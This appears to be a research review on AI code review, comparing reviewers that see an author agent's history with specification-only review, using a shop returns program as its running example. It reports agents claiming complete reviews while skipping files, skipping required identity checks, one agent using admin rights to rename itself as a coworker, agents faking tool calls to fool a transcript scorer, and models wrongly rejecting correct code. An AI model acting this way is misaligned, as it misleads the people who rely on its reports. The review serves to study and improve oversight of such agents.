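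These gains don't seem to come from writing more comments. Across the six combinations, reviewers with the messages made 1,890 comments and reviewers without any history made 1,945. But Luo, Gao and colleagues didn't measure precision, so the history may also have led to more false findings.

The larger problem is that the user's request was part of the history, so the reviewer without the history had no description of the task either. Many of the problems come from comparing the code with a solution to that task, so a reviewer who knows what the program was supposed to do has an obvious advantage. Luo, Gao and colleagues point out that nearly all the questions in their lists cite events beyond the request. This shows that the reviewers used the rest of the history, but not that it produced the gain. A third, specification-only reviewer, given just the code and the request, would have shown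 how much of the gain came from the request and how much from the rest of the history.

### Separating the history from the specification

Both research groups changed two things at once. An experiment with four conditions could separate them, by varying the history and the specification independently. The F1 scores in this table are from Song's first experiment:

| | Specification withheld | Specification given |
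|---|---|---|
| **History hidden** | Artifact-only review: 28.6% | Specification-only review: 23.8% |
| **History shown** | History with the request removed: not tested | Same-session review: 27.1% |

Song's main comparison is between artifact-only review and same-session review, which differ in both respects. The gap of 1.5 points splits into two steps:

28.6 − 27.1 = (28.6 − 23.8) + (23.8 − 27.1) = 4.8 − 3.3 = 1.5

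The reviewer gained the 4.8 points when the request was removed, with the history hidden throughout. It lost the 3.3 points when the history was hidden but the request was kept. On this reading, hiding the history made the review slightly worse. The changes of language and the missing records make this result unreliable, but it comes from the comparison closest to the one that matters for specification-only review, and it counts against hiding the history.

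The untested condition would show whether the two changes interact. The history might mislead only a reviewer that has no specification to check it against. The author's reasons for using the order date in the shop's code, for instance, might win over a reviewer who lacks R1 but not one who has it. The size of the interaction is the effect of the specification with the history hidden, minus its effect with the history shown:

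interaction = (specification-only − artifact-only) − (history and specification − history alone)

The history-alone condition is awkward to build. The request is usually the first message in the conversation, and the author tends to repeat it when planning, so somebody would have to remove every copy. A developer who already has a specification can avoid this problem by running only the two conditions on the right of the table.

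A good version of the experiment would use one model, one prompt and one language. Reviewers who see the history should read it as a transcript in a fresh session, so that the effect of seeing it isn't confused with the effect of continuing the author's conversation. The defects should include the author's own mistakes, some of them detectable only by checking the work against the specification, and some of the artifacts should be correct so that false rejections can be counted. It would also help to give some reviewers irrelevant text as long as the history, to test whether length alone makes reviews worse. Song also calls for a design that varies the author model, the reviewer model and the context independently.

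### How well agents check their own work

Same-session checking works better than its reputation suggests, at least when the author can run the code. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each attempt, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and ran the official test on it. This let them compare the true result with what the agent's own checks had shown.

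The agents checked their work in more than 99% of cases, and their checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions on average, with a range of 49% to 72%. The solution was wrong 93% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when the checks found nothing.

That last figure seems out of line with the others because the first solution was so often wrong. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 were right and 68 wrong. The checks rejected about 42 of the wrong ones and passed the other 26, along with about 29 of the right ones. So only about 29 of the 55 solutions that passed were right.

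More capable agents were not better at catching their own errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%. This is probably because stronger agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so the rest are harder to find.

The 61% can't be compared with the 28% recall in Song's same-session reviews, because these agents could run their programs and needed to find only one fault to recognise a solution as wrong. Luo, Wei and colleagues also didn't compare the agents with a fresh reviewer, and they relied on language models to label what each agent's checks had shown. Still, the agents caught most of their errors while able to see their whole history, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model in its own session simply approves what it has written.

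### Why the history might do harm

One proposed reason that hiding the history could help is that models tend to stick to their earlier choices. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice, and could then change their answer. They kept their first answer more often when they could see it than when it was hidden, and the effect depended on the answer being their own. This supports reviewing in a fresh session, though answering factual questions is quite different from reviewing code.

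A coding agent can also become committed to a line of work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent had spent more than eight hours rebuilding a program called delta. When it resumed, it kept checking the colouring of code, which accounted for only one of its 173 failing tests, and it passed no new tests in the next hour. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features in their first hour, while the resumed session compared six. Both fresh sessions soon passed more tests than the resumed one. But on two other projects, the fresh session's early lead was only about half a point.

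Hiding the history can't remove all influence from earlier work, because the reviewer still has to read the artifact. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a wrong draft influenced a model's later attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, generally even when the model had correctly recognised the draft as wrong. A specification-only reviewer also sees the wrong draft, which may be one reason to have somebody write tests before seeing the code.

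The other proposed mechanism is the length of the context. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had models complete it again, with or without extra text in the prompt. With the extra text, the models stopped sooner and used fewer words associated with checking and doubt. This happened even with only 128 extra tokens, so the effect is not limited to very long sessions.

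*SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on reviewing 350 proposed code changes. All eight found fewer of the problems that human reviewers had raised as the prompt included more context. A 2,000-token prompt with the change and a summary produced better results than a 2,500-token prompt with fuller context. The added material was code, though, so the result is weak evidence of how seeing an author's conversation would affect a review. Because the two prompts differed by only 500 tokens, the kind of material probably matters more than the amount.

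Two further experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the history, because they removed earlier conversation and kept the task the same. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), removing a model's own earlier replies raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90% and Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. A third model's gain of about ten points was not statistically significant. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested models that were stuck while revising a text to meet exact requirements. Clearing the earlier conversation but keeping the current draft raised final successes from 9 to 18 of 83 cases for a Llama model, and from 4 to 10 of 120 for a GLM model.

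Both experiments measured how well a model finishes its own task, and the second looked only at cases where the model was already repeating itself without making progress. They give a good reason to restart a struggling author. It is less certain that a reviewer would benefit in the same way, because the history sometimes helps it find defects. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) tested whether models could work out which other parts of an artifact needed changing after a revision. Every model did better with the conversation than with the finished artifact alone, and better still with both. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, scored 81.7% with the artifact, 86.7% with the conversation and 90.3% with both. The benchmark focuses on artifacts that people make in conversation, so the links between their parts may appear only in the conversation.

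## What can a reviewer learn only from the development history?

Finished work doesn't always show that a requirement changed during development, or that the author did something without permission, reported a check it never ran, or had already tried the obvious alternative. A reviewer often can't recover these facts by reading the code more carefully.

### A requirement that changed

If the shop's manager did switch to the order date during the session, a specification-only reviewer that fails the code on R1 makes a false rejection, even though it read the requirement and the code correctly. An author agent that acted on the finding would break working software.

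Instructions can also change by accident. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks, and identify where each error began. In ten runs, the error began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. A reviewer with the user's original question could catch this without the history, but a reviewer with only the manager's version would check the answers against the wrong question.

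So it matters who changed the requirement. The user can replace the delivery date with the order date, but the author can't, even with good reasons.

### Results and conduct

Specification-only review checks whether the artifact does what the specification requires, but not what the author did to produce it or whether the author was permitted to do it.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Using administrator rights in the company chat, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns without getting an answer. This run failed, but the agent could have found the code some other way and finished the job. Someone who reviewed only the finished job would then have seen nothing wrong, even though the account still had the wrong name.

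In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) measured how often agents break rules in runs with good results. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the record of the agent's actions against them. On a customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for the outcome in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of them (83%).

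That figure sounds worse than it is, because 449 of the 723 violations the tool counted for this model consisted of writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. But another model, o4-mini, skipped a required identity check seven times before changing a customer's account, which is a serious breach even if every change was correct. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Levy and colleagues in which web agents violated a policy on safe actions in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. Both results come from models that are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

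A reviewer who checks the agent's conduct still needs to check the result. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex's score for obeying rules about output to predict which runs had failed, and at one cut-off they identified only 48% of the failures. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) points out that an action allowed early on can become forbidden once an authorisation expires or the recipient changes, so a conduct reviewer also needs to know the order of events.

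### Checks that never happened

A specification-only reviewer who can run code can repeat the author's tests, and so should soon catch a false claim that they passed. Other claims are harder to check. Suppose the shop's author reports that it read every file that uses `order_date` and found no other problems. The reviewer has to repeat the whole search or take the author's word for it. With the development history, the reviewer could see which files the author opened.

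Such claims are often false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit and a check before a software release. The files always fitted in the model's context. A program used the tool records to determine which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even by that generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that it had left files unread.

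The researchers had also planted defects in the files:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed to have read them all | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of these runs came from a task on mathematical proofs whose defects were harder to spot. But their users knew that the review was incomplete. The record was also a good guide to what an agent would miss. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

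Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. They do apply well to reviewers, since the tasks involved reviewing files. A specification-only reviewer that reports no defects may have skipped half the code, so somebody should be able to check its history too.

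Wang and colleagues cite this result. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in their own study (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on that evidence. For instance, a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have reached 74% of the failures, more than any other safeguard they considered. This estimate is based on a model's assessment of what would have helped, since nobody reran the agents with such a judge. The model was also looking for the cause of a known failure, which makes a warning sign much easier to recognise. The study left out successful runs, so it can't show how often the judge would raise a false alarm.

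### Options the author rejected

The shop's author may have tried using the delivery date first and found that the courier had left it blank for a third of orders. A reviewer who doesn't know this will recommend the delivery date, and the author will either argue or repeat the failed attempt.

Human reviewers want this kind of information. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, asked 17 practitioners what made it hard to review AI-written changes that span several files. One complaint was that agents don't explain why they chose a solution, what they assumed or what the other options were. Seven of them later helped design a review tool. One of its views splits a change into the smallest pieces that can work separately and links each piece to the relevant parts of the prompt and the model's reasoning.

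The researchers then showed an animated demonstration to 43 software practitioners. They discarded another 54 survey responses that appeared to have been written by language models. The view with the linked reasoning scored 3.91 out of 5, the highest of the three views, and 63% of respondents agreed that the whole tool would help them make better decisions about merging code.

This is evidence about what reviewers would like, not about what helps them find defects. Nobody in the survey reviewed any code with the tool, and the demonstration combined the reasoning with several other features. Heander and colleagues also warn that a model's reasoning transcript may be confabulated, giving a plausible story instead of the real reasons.

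The reviewer often needs the fact behind the rejection more than the history of it. With access to the order records, it could count the blank delivery dates itself. The history matters more when the reviewer can't repeat the attempt, for instance because the courier's service was down that day.

### When part of the record is missing

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tests how an abridged record affects a model's judgment of an agent's run. For each of about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, seven models judged the same run with the full record, with part of it hidden, and with the hidden part restored.

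Of the verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31.0% failed when a single combined action replaced several detailed steps, 30.9% when the record showed only the result of work the agent had delegated, and 20.3% when a marker replaced part of the earlier history.

A "failure" here could be a wrong verdict or no usable verdict, and which was more common depended on the instructions. With detailed steps combined, models that simply gave a verdict failed 16.4% of the time, almost always by giving the wrong one. Models that first had to identify their evidence failed 34.5% of the time, but mostly by giving no verdict, which seems a sensible response to missing evidence.

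Restoring the hidden steps repaired most of the damage. Out of 100 verdicts that were correct with the full record, 69 stayed correct after the steps were combined. Restoring the steps recovered 87.9% of the 31 failures and spoiled 5.3% of the 69 survivors:

69 + (0.879 × 31) − (0.053 × 69) ≈ 93

In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83% of failures, while asking again without restoring anything recovered only 23% to 33%. So the missing information caused many of the failures, though some came from unstable verdicts.

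These failure rates can't show whether hiding the record ever helps, because they leave out every case that the model judged wrongly even with the full record. The models were also judging agents' actions, often for safety, so unsurprisingly they needed to see those actions. A reviewer checking code against R2 may need the record far less.

### Keeping the facts without the excuses

A reviewer doesn't have to receive the whole development history. A changed requirement normally appears in the user's messages, proof that a check ran appears in the tool results, and the excuses are mostly in the author's own messages. Luo, Gao and colleagues note that comparing an agent's messages with its tool results can expose assumptions it never tested and claims that go beyond its recorded checks.

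When requirements change, the simplest remedy is to write each agreed change into the specification. The user should make or approve each change, because an author that can edit the specification can excuse any mistake. None of these studies tested this remedy. Wang and colleagues estimate that a written task contract would have covered 67% of the failures they studied, but their contract is fixed at the start, and the estimate again rests on a model's judgement.

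A separate conduct check has more evidence behind it. AgentPex costs about two cents per run, and people who examined 13 violations it had flagged found no false alarms, though 13 is a small sample. The checker also doesn't need the author's private reasoning. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the request, the visible history and the details of each tool call, but no hidden reasoning. *GroundEval* (2026) also relies on observable actions, so its scores don't depend on whether the agent's stated reasoning is faithful. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge only the agent's report and a computed list of the files the agent had read.

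The author must not be able to alter these records. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, some expected a scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with tampering. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. None of these studies combined a conduct check with specification-only review of the same work, so nobody knows how much the two would catch together.

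The remaining option is to reveal the history after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. The author's excuses can't influence that verdict, and the reviewer still gets the facts before anyone acts on it. If the reviewer then records a second verdict, a person can compare the two to see which findings the history changed.

Nobody seems to have tested this on finished code. The restored records in Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment come closest, but their models had seen part of the history from the start. Another part of that experiment gives some reason for caution, because some models did much worse when they reconsidered their own recorded verdicts without new evidence. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy (which gives each possible answer equal weight) fell from 55.5% to 13.8%, even with the full record. A reviewer could also err by holding too firmly to its first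 verdict, as models did in the experiment on visible first answers.

A strict rule for the second stage might limit both problems. The reviewer could withdraw a finding only by pointing to a message from the user or a tool result that resolves it. In the shop's case, a message from the manager would settle R1, but the author's explanations alone could not excuse the wrong refund or the missing record.

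## How accurately can a model judge code against its specification?

In the simplest form of specification-only review, the reviewer gives a single verdict on whether a program does what its description says it should. Models from 2024 and 2025 often rejected correct programs when they judged by reading alone. In the closest test with newer models, which could also run the code, the models rarely rejected correct programs but accepted about half or more of the incorrect ones.

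### Recognising correct programs

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models a description of a task and a Python program for it, with no tests, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The 700 or so programs came from three public benchmarks: HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short programming tasks, and QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms. Every program was correct, so the right answer was always yes. The study's *recognition rate* is the share of them that a model passed:

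recognition rate = correct programs passed / all correct programs

A recognition rate of 70% therefore means a false rejection rate of 30%.

The plain prompt asked only for a yes or no. An "obligations" prompt told the model to list what the description required and check the code against each item. A "comparison" prompt told it to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two.

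| Model | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 52.4% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| | Obligations | 72.0% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| | Comparison | 85.4% | 68.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Plain | 59.1% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| | Obligations | 67.7% | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | Comparison | 73.8% | 62.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Plain | 78.0% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| | Obligations | 82.9% | 66.1% | 77.5% |
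| | Comparison | 78.0% | 62.7% | 82.5% |

With the plain prompt, the models wrongly rejected between 20% and 48% of the correct programs. The two longer prompts did better in 14 of 18 comparisons and worse in three. The three declines were 15 points for GPT-4o on MBPP with the obligations prompt, four points for Gemini on MBPP with the comparison prompt, and one program for Claude on QuixBugs.

It's hard to say whether the longer prompts made the models better reviewers. The study included no faulty programs, so a model that passed everything would have scored 100%, and the models may have scored higher just by being more lenient. All three models are also old now.

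### Adding faulty programs

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) filled the main gap by pairing each correct program with a faulty version, for more than 1,400 programs in all. The faults included wrong operators, wrong values and missing steps. Five models judged every program under three prompts. The plain prompt again asked only for a verdict, the explain prompt also asked for a reason, and the fix prompt asked for a reason and a corrected program if the verdict was no.

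In this table, the first figure in each pair is the false acceptance rate and the second is the false rejection rate, both in percent:

| Model | Benchmark | Plain | Explain | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 2.4 / 26.2 | 0 / 58.5 | 0 / 73.2 |
| | MBPP | 3.7 / 35.9 | 0 / 74.1 | near 0 / 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 8.5 / 25.6 | 7.3 / 23.2 | 5.5 / 34.1 |
| | MBPP | 10.3 / 34.7 | 11.1 / 35.1 | 7.7 / 39.6 |
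| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 2.4 / 26.2 | 1.2 / 34.1 | 0.6 / 36.0 |
| | MBPP | 6.6 / 58.5 | 6.9 / 55.7 | 5.4 / 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 17.1 / 57.3 | 6.7 / 86.6 | 6.1 / 84.1 |
| | MBPP | 3.6 / 74.7 | 0.4 / 91.9 | 1.9 / 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | HumanEval | 6.7 / 35.9 | 14.6 / 31.1 | 4.9 / 48.8 |
| | MBPP | 5.3 / 60.9 | 7.1 / 47.8 | 4.3 / 74.3 |

False rejections were much more common than false acceptances. Jin and Chen call this tendency to find fault with correct code *overcorrection*. The fix prompt made it worse for every model on both benchmarks, and GPT-4o was affected most. On MBPP, switching GPT-4o from the plain prompt to the fix prompt prevented about 19 false acceptances but added 267 false rejections. GPT-4o then rejected nearly everything, so its verdicts carried very little information.

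False acceptance was more common on QuixBugs, where Mistral passed 40% of the faulty programs with the plain prompt and Gemini passed 22.5%.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. With a plain prompt on HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 48% of correct programs in the 2025 study and 26% in the 2026 one. Some rejections may also be defensible, because a short description can allow several behaviours while the benchmark's program implements only one.

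### What the wrong rejections claimed

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false rejections, and four kinds made up 87% of them. The last column illustrates these with invented complaints about a corrected version of the shop's returns program, which now counts from delivery, refunds the amount paid and records every refusal.

| Claimed fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
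| Wrong logic | 48.2% | "The refund logic is incorrect", with no case where it fails |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code never checks that the goods are undamaged |
| Wrong boundary | 13.2% | `> 30` should be `>= 30` |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code should also record accepted requests |

Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare. The models were mostly claiming that working code didn't work.

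Models often do better when they reason before answering, but these prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to correct it. The request for an explanation could still affect the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before it answers, and a request to explain and repair the fault suggests that there is one. The request may also lead the model to judge whether the code could be better instead of whether it meets the requirement. The obligations and comparison prompts of the 2025 study put the analysis before the verdict, which may be part of why they usually helped.

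Jin and Chen suggest another cause, which is that a model may treat the frequency of boundary mistakes in real code as evidence against the program in front of it. None of these explanations has direct experimental support. The explain prompt also didn't affect every model the same way, and Mistral wrongly rejected fewer programs with it. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, also found that wording had large effects when models chose between two pieces of code. With the code unchanged, a distracting cue in the prompt cut one GPT-based judge's accuracy on test generation from 77% to 63%.

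### Whether the reasons support the verdict

A developer who doubts a rejection will naturally read the model's reason for it. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each reason agreed with its verdict, regardless of whether the verdict was right. Most did. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected the program and then described it as correct. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it passed the program and then described a defect. It is therefore worth rechecking a program that Gemini passes if its explanation describes a defect.

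Jin and Chen also examined cases where a model had rightly rejected a faulty program. In its explanation, the model described the right symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but the right type of fault in only 38% to 75%. The symptoms were easy to get right because they were broad categories such as "incorrect output", which fits most broken programs.

The low figure may understate the model's accuracy, judging by the example Jin and Chen print. A function that counts digits should loop until the number reaches 0, but the faulty version stops at 12. The model identified that line and explained what it should do. Jin and Chen count this as a misdiagnosis because the model called the fault missing logic instead of a wrong value, but a programmer could have fixed the code from the model's explanation.

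### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses a model's own fix to test its rejection of a program. The filter runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description.

- If the original passes and the fix behaves identically, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also overturns the rejection.
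- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

The filter cut the five models' average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. No model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points.

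These are large improvements, but the filter used the benchmark's tests, which a specification-only reviewer wouldn't have. A team that had those tests could run them on the program directly and would hardly need the model's verdict. With only the extra tests, the benefit would probably be smaller. Still, the experiment shows that running the code eliminates many of the invented faults.

### Results with 2026 models

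In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested a setup much closer to everyday specification-only review. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a large web framework. The reviewers saw the original problem report, the code and the proposed change, but not the coding agent's messages. They could also write and run their own tests.

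All 90 changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports. Using a stronger set of tests and a later check of the labels, Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. They varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. The table again gives false acceptance and then false rejection, in percent:

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
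|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67 / 6 | 47 / 6 | 45 / 6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65 / 6 | 60 / 9 | 49 / 9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78 / 6 | 64 / 20 | 51 / 11 |

This is the reverse of the pattern in the older models. One likely reason is the choice of programs, since any change with an obvious fault would already have failed the original tests. Subtle faults are harder to judge. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026), small models picked the correct program out of two 94% of the time on easy problems and 45% on hard ones. The instructions also differed. Shen and colleagues told the reviewer to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

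Running the code probably helped too. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 included a concrete input and its output, or a command and its result. Language models examined all 27 false rejections and found that 18 described a real defect that the project's official fix also had, and five described a real defect outside the scope of the report. Only one described a defect that didn't occur. These reviews were very different from the vague claims of wrong logic in the older study, but this experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from better models.

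The false acceptance rates probably overstate the reviewers' errors. The stronger tests derive from the official fix and may check behaviour that the report never asked for. After the experiment, Opus 5.5 judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong changes, and didn't require it for 32. At medium and high effort, Opus accepted just one of the six. Many of the false acceptances may therefore have been reasonable, though six cases are too few to establish a rate and a model made the judgement.

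In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the written feedback identified the defect that made the change wrong. A team that reads only the verdict would miss those defects.

Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. It could often reproduce a fix from the problem report alone, and in those cases it accepted more wrong changes (64% against 27% at medium effort). Results on new, private code could therefore be better or worse. Two of the three researchers belong to the project behind Trust My Bot, a tool that puts an AI reviewer in front of every change, so their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does not favour their own product. They had registered their plan in advance only for Opus.

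Other 2026 results on related tasks also show more false acceptance than false rejection. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged whether formal specifications, which state a program's required behaviour in precise logic, matched problems written in ordinary language. It wrongly rejected 26 of the 336 that matched (8%) and wrongly accepted 49 of the 191 that didn't (26%). In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had properties such as freedom from overflow. They missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms. A team can't assume its reviewer is too strict or too lenient without testing it on the kind of work the team does.

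### When most programs are correct

A competent author writes far more correct programs than faulty ones, so a false rejection rate that seems tolerable can still make most of a reviewer's rejections wrong. Suppose an author writes 100 programs, 80 of them correct, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 25% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 20% of the faulty ones. The reviewer then rejects 20 correct programs and 16 faulty ones.

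| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Faulty | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The reviewer catches 16 of the 20 faulty programs, a recall of 80%. But it rejects 36 programs in total, so only 44% of its rejections are correct. A pass is much more reliable, since 60 of the 64 programs that pass are correct.

A larger share of the rejections are wrong when the author makes fewer mistakes. If 95 of the 100 programs are correct, the same reviewer rejects about 28, of which four are faulty. Half of the programs in Jin and Chen's benchmarks were faulty, so a reviewer's rejections would be less reliable on a good author's work than on those benchmarks.

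A person can dismiss an obviously wrong rejection, but an agent that must act on every rejection will rewrite 20 correct programs. Whether the review helps then depends on how many of those the agent breaks. If it repairs 12 of the 16 faulty programs it rewrites and breaks five of the 20 correct ones, the number of faulty programs falls from 20 to 13. If it breaks 12 correct programs instead, the number of faulty programs is still 20 after 36 rewrites.

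Shen and colleagues' figures are more encouraging. By their count, about 17% of the Django changes that pass the original tests are wrong. At that rate, Opus 5.5 at medium effort would reject about 14 changes in 100, and about nine of those rejections would be correct. The share of correct work among the accepted changes would rise from 83% to 91%. That's a modest gain, but an agent acting on those rejections would waste much less effort.

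Repeating the review until the program passes doesn't necessarily correct a false rejection. Suppose the shop's author changes `> 30` to `>= 30` because the reviewer wrongly rejected the original. The program now refuses customers on the thirtieth day, which breaks R1. If the reviewer makes the same mistake again, it will pass the program, and the false rejection will have led to a false acceptance.

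Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer cite the exact requirement and give a concrete input that violates it. Here the reviewer would have to find a return that R1 forbids and the original code allows. A request on day 30 wouldn't qualify because R1 allows it, so the author would have good reason to leave the code unchanged.

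## Does checking one requirement at a time work better?

A model that gives one verdict on a whole program can overlook a requirement without anyone noticing. If it has to judge each requirement separately, an overlooked one is easier to spot. Evidence from fields other than software suggests that this helps models catch omissions, but nobody seems to have shown that it makes their verdicts on code more accurate.

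### Tracing forward and backward

Safety-critical projects already check requirements individually. Under the main safety standards for cars, medical devices and aircraft, developers must trace each requirement to its code and tests and be able to show those links in an audit, according to Schlathölter's *ReqToCode* (2026).

Projects usually keep the links in a *traceability matrix*, a table with a row for each requirement and columns for its design, code and tests. In a forward trace, an empty cell means the requirement has no code or no test. A backward trace finds what NASA's software engineering handbook calls "orphan" elements, such as code that meets no requirement. Unneeded features add complexity and, as NASA notes, more places where something can go wrong.

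An orphan isn't always a mistake. NASA has the project team and assurance staff discuss whether the software needs it, and if it does, they add the missing requirement.

Matrices are expensive to maintain. Schlathölter cites a study of 55 practitioners in which 80% named cost as the main barrier to traceability. Matrices also go out of date, because a developer can delete a function without updating the matrix that points to it. A model acting as reviewer could rebuild the matrix at every review, which would remove most of the upkeep if the model's links were reliable.

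### The procedure

A model can carry out the same checks in four steps:

1. Split the specification into requirements that each state one testable thing. Put vague or contradictory text on a separate list for a person to resolve.
2. For each requirement, find all the code that concerns it.
3. Return "met", "not met" or "cannot tell", and cite the lines that support the verdict.
4. Go back through the code, name the requirement behind each thing it does, and list whatever has none.

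For the shop's returns program, the first three steps give this table:

| Requirement | Code found | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: accept a return requested within 30 days of delivery | `(today - order.order_date).days > 30` | Not met | Refuses a return 26 days after delivery if the order is 35 days old |
| R2: refund the amount paid | `return order.list_price` | Not met | Refunds €80 for a jacket that sold for €60 |
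| R3: record every refused request | `return None` | Not met | Refuses the request, and no line writes a record |

The verdict on R3 depends on this function being the whole program. If code the reviewer can't see calls the function, that code might write the record, and "cannot tell" would be the right answer. The reviewer can't cite a line for missing behaviour, so it should say where it looked.

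Besides the order date and the list price, the backward trace finds that the code refuses requests after 30 days, which the table doesn't show. R1 only specifies which returns to accept. R3 implies that the shop refuses some requests, and the manager almost certainly means the late ones, but somebody should confirm it. Backward tracing is most useful for finding additions that break no requirement, such as code that signs every customer up for a newsletter, which would leave the table above unchanged.

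*LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) describes a similar procedure at the carmaker NIO, where Zhou works. One agent turned written security requirements into rules, and another checked the code against each rule. The second agent could not accept a rule as satisfied just because a name or comment suggested it was, so the shop's comment would not have counted as evidence.

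The first agent reported 75 problems with the requirements among 222 items. One password rule came with an example that broke it, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. The second agent checked the code for the cars' WiFi, which had already passed its tests, and returned eight verdicts of "fail" or "unknown". People inspected some of these and found no false alarms, and the developers fixed one serious bug. The results are promising but few, and Zhou and colleagues didn't count the violations the agents missed.

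### Finding the code and judging it

Finding the code that concerns a requirement is a different task from judging whether the code satisfies it. For example, the shop's function concerns all three requirements but violates all of them.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *R2Code*, tested only how well a system finds the code related to each requirement. In their system, a model describes each requirement by its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and each piece of code by its purpose, control flow, effects on variables and return values. The model scores how well the corresponding parts match, and the system averages the scores. The model then explains the proposed link and compares the explanation with the requirement, which can raise or lower the score. A link counts as correct even if the code only partly implements the requirement.

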